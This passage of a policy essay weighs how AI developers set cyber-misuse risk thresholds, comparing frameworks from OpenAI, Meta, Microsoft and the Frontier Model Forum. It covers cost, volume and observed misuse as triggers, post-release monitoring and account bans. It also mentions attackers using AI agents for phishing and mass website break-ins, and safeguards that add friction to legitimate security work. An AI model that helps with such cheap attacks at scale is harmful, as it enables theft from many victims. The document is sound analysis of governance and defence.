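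### The case for high thresholds

OpenAI acknowledges that its risk threshold is high. It says that its other safety measures cover many less severe harms, and that a high threshold ensures the worst risks get enough attention. This is a good reason not to treat every phishing email as a catastrophe, but it is less convincing for cheap attacks at scale, whose total harm could be very large even though each theft is small. Whether that total belongs with the worst risks depends on estimates of expected harm, which are still very uncertain.

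Companies can also handle ordinary misuse through usage rules, monitoring and bans. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that this system catches people. The forum post on OpenAI's 2025 revision adds that someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. A company can then withdraw the model. Cheap attacks usually grow gradually, so this argument applies better to them than to a sudden attack on a power grid.

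The post limits the argument to models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw. This limit matters because some attackers already use downloadable models, for which a threshold applied before release is one of the few chances to intervene. Misuse is also harder to notice than the argument assumes, since several of the known agent campaigns were discovered only because the attackers left their servers exposed.

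Another reply is that criminals can already carry out simple attacks without AI. OpenAI's framework adopts a version of this argument by tracking only harms that would be "net new" compared with the tools of 2021. But it counts a harm as new if those tools couldn't produce it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Harm from AI-assisted phishing or password reuse could therefore still count as new, even though people could already do both without AI.

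Real break-ins support each side in different cases. AI adds little when attackers exploit one popular flaw on a mass scale, because ordinary scanning software already does that. But probing 1,200 different websites at about $60 per successful break-in looks new in cost and possibly in scale.

The strongest objection to lower thresholds is the burden on defenders. Security staff use the same abilities as attackers to test their own systems, and the Forum says companies have to weigh those benefits. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted and might slow or stop legitimate work, including some not directly related to security. If a much lower threshold brought similar restrictions to many more models, small organisations without special access could lose help with the basic security problems that cheap attacks exploit.

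A low threshold would also quickly stop distinguishing between models. AI-written phishing emails did as well as experts' emails in 2024, so almost any current model, including those anyone can download, would meet a threshold set at convincing phishing. This is a good argument against attaching severe restrictions to that ability, but it doesn't rule out lighter measures at a lower level. Microsoft and OpenAI already have lower levels that mention simple or known attacks.

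### Cost, volume and observed misuse as triggers

Cost, volume and observed misuse already appear in these documents, but mostly as factors to consider rather than conditions that require a company to act.

Meta's fraud outcome comes closest to a volume trigger, because it depends on widespread damage and not on the difficulty of any one scam. Meta doesn't put a number on "widespread" there, so people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outcome thresholds generally link a model directly to real harm, but developers find it hard to define realistic scenarios and test for them.

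The Forum says a model crosses a critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that unskilled attackers need. A very cheap model could therefore qualify by saving attackers resources or time, without teaching them a new skill. But the Forum doesn't say how large the reduction must be, and it acknowledges that companies still have to judge for themselves what "significant" help means. Measuring the time and cost of each stage of an attack, as Rodriguez and colleagues proposed, could supply some of the missing figures.

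OpenAI gives observed misuse a clearer role. Its governance framework lists monitoring after release, research on attackers and investigations of serious incidents among the evidence the company uses to assess risk and decide whether it needs more safeguards. The Forum likewise advises companies to update their assumptions with reports of real incidents. Neither OpenAI nor the Forum sets a number of victims or banned accounts at which a company would have to act.

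A trigger of that kind would take effect only after some people had been harmed, which would be unacceptable for an attack that could cause a disaster the first time. The delay would do less harm in the case of thousands of small thefts. The trigger would still depend on how much of an attack each company can see.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to make AI developers, the companies that host models, and users secure the systems they control. It lists weak access controls and insecure software among problems that have persisted for decades. These measures would reduce the harm from cheap attacks whether or not the model involved had crossed a risk threshold, even if the attacker had downloaded it.

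OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's reasons concerned monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and keeping powerful models contained. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the same subjects from research to release. Those changes respond to what the strongest models might do, and OpenAI didn't list the volume of simple attacks among its reasons.
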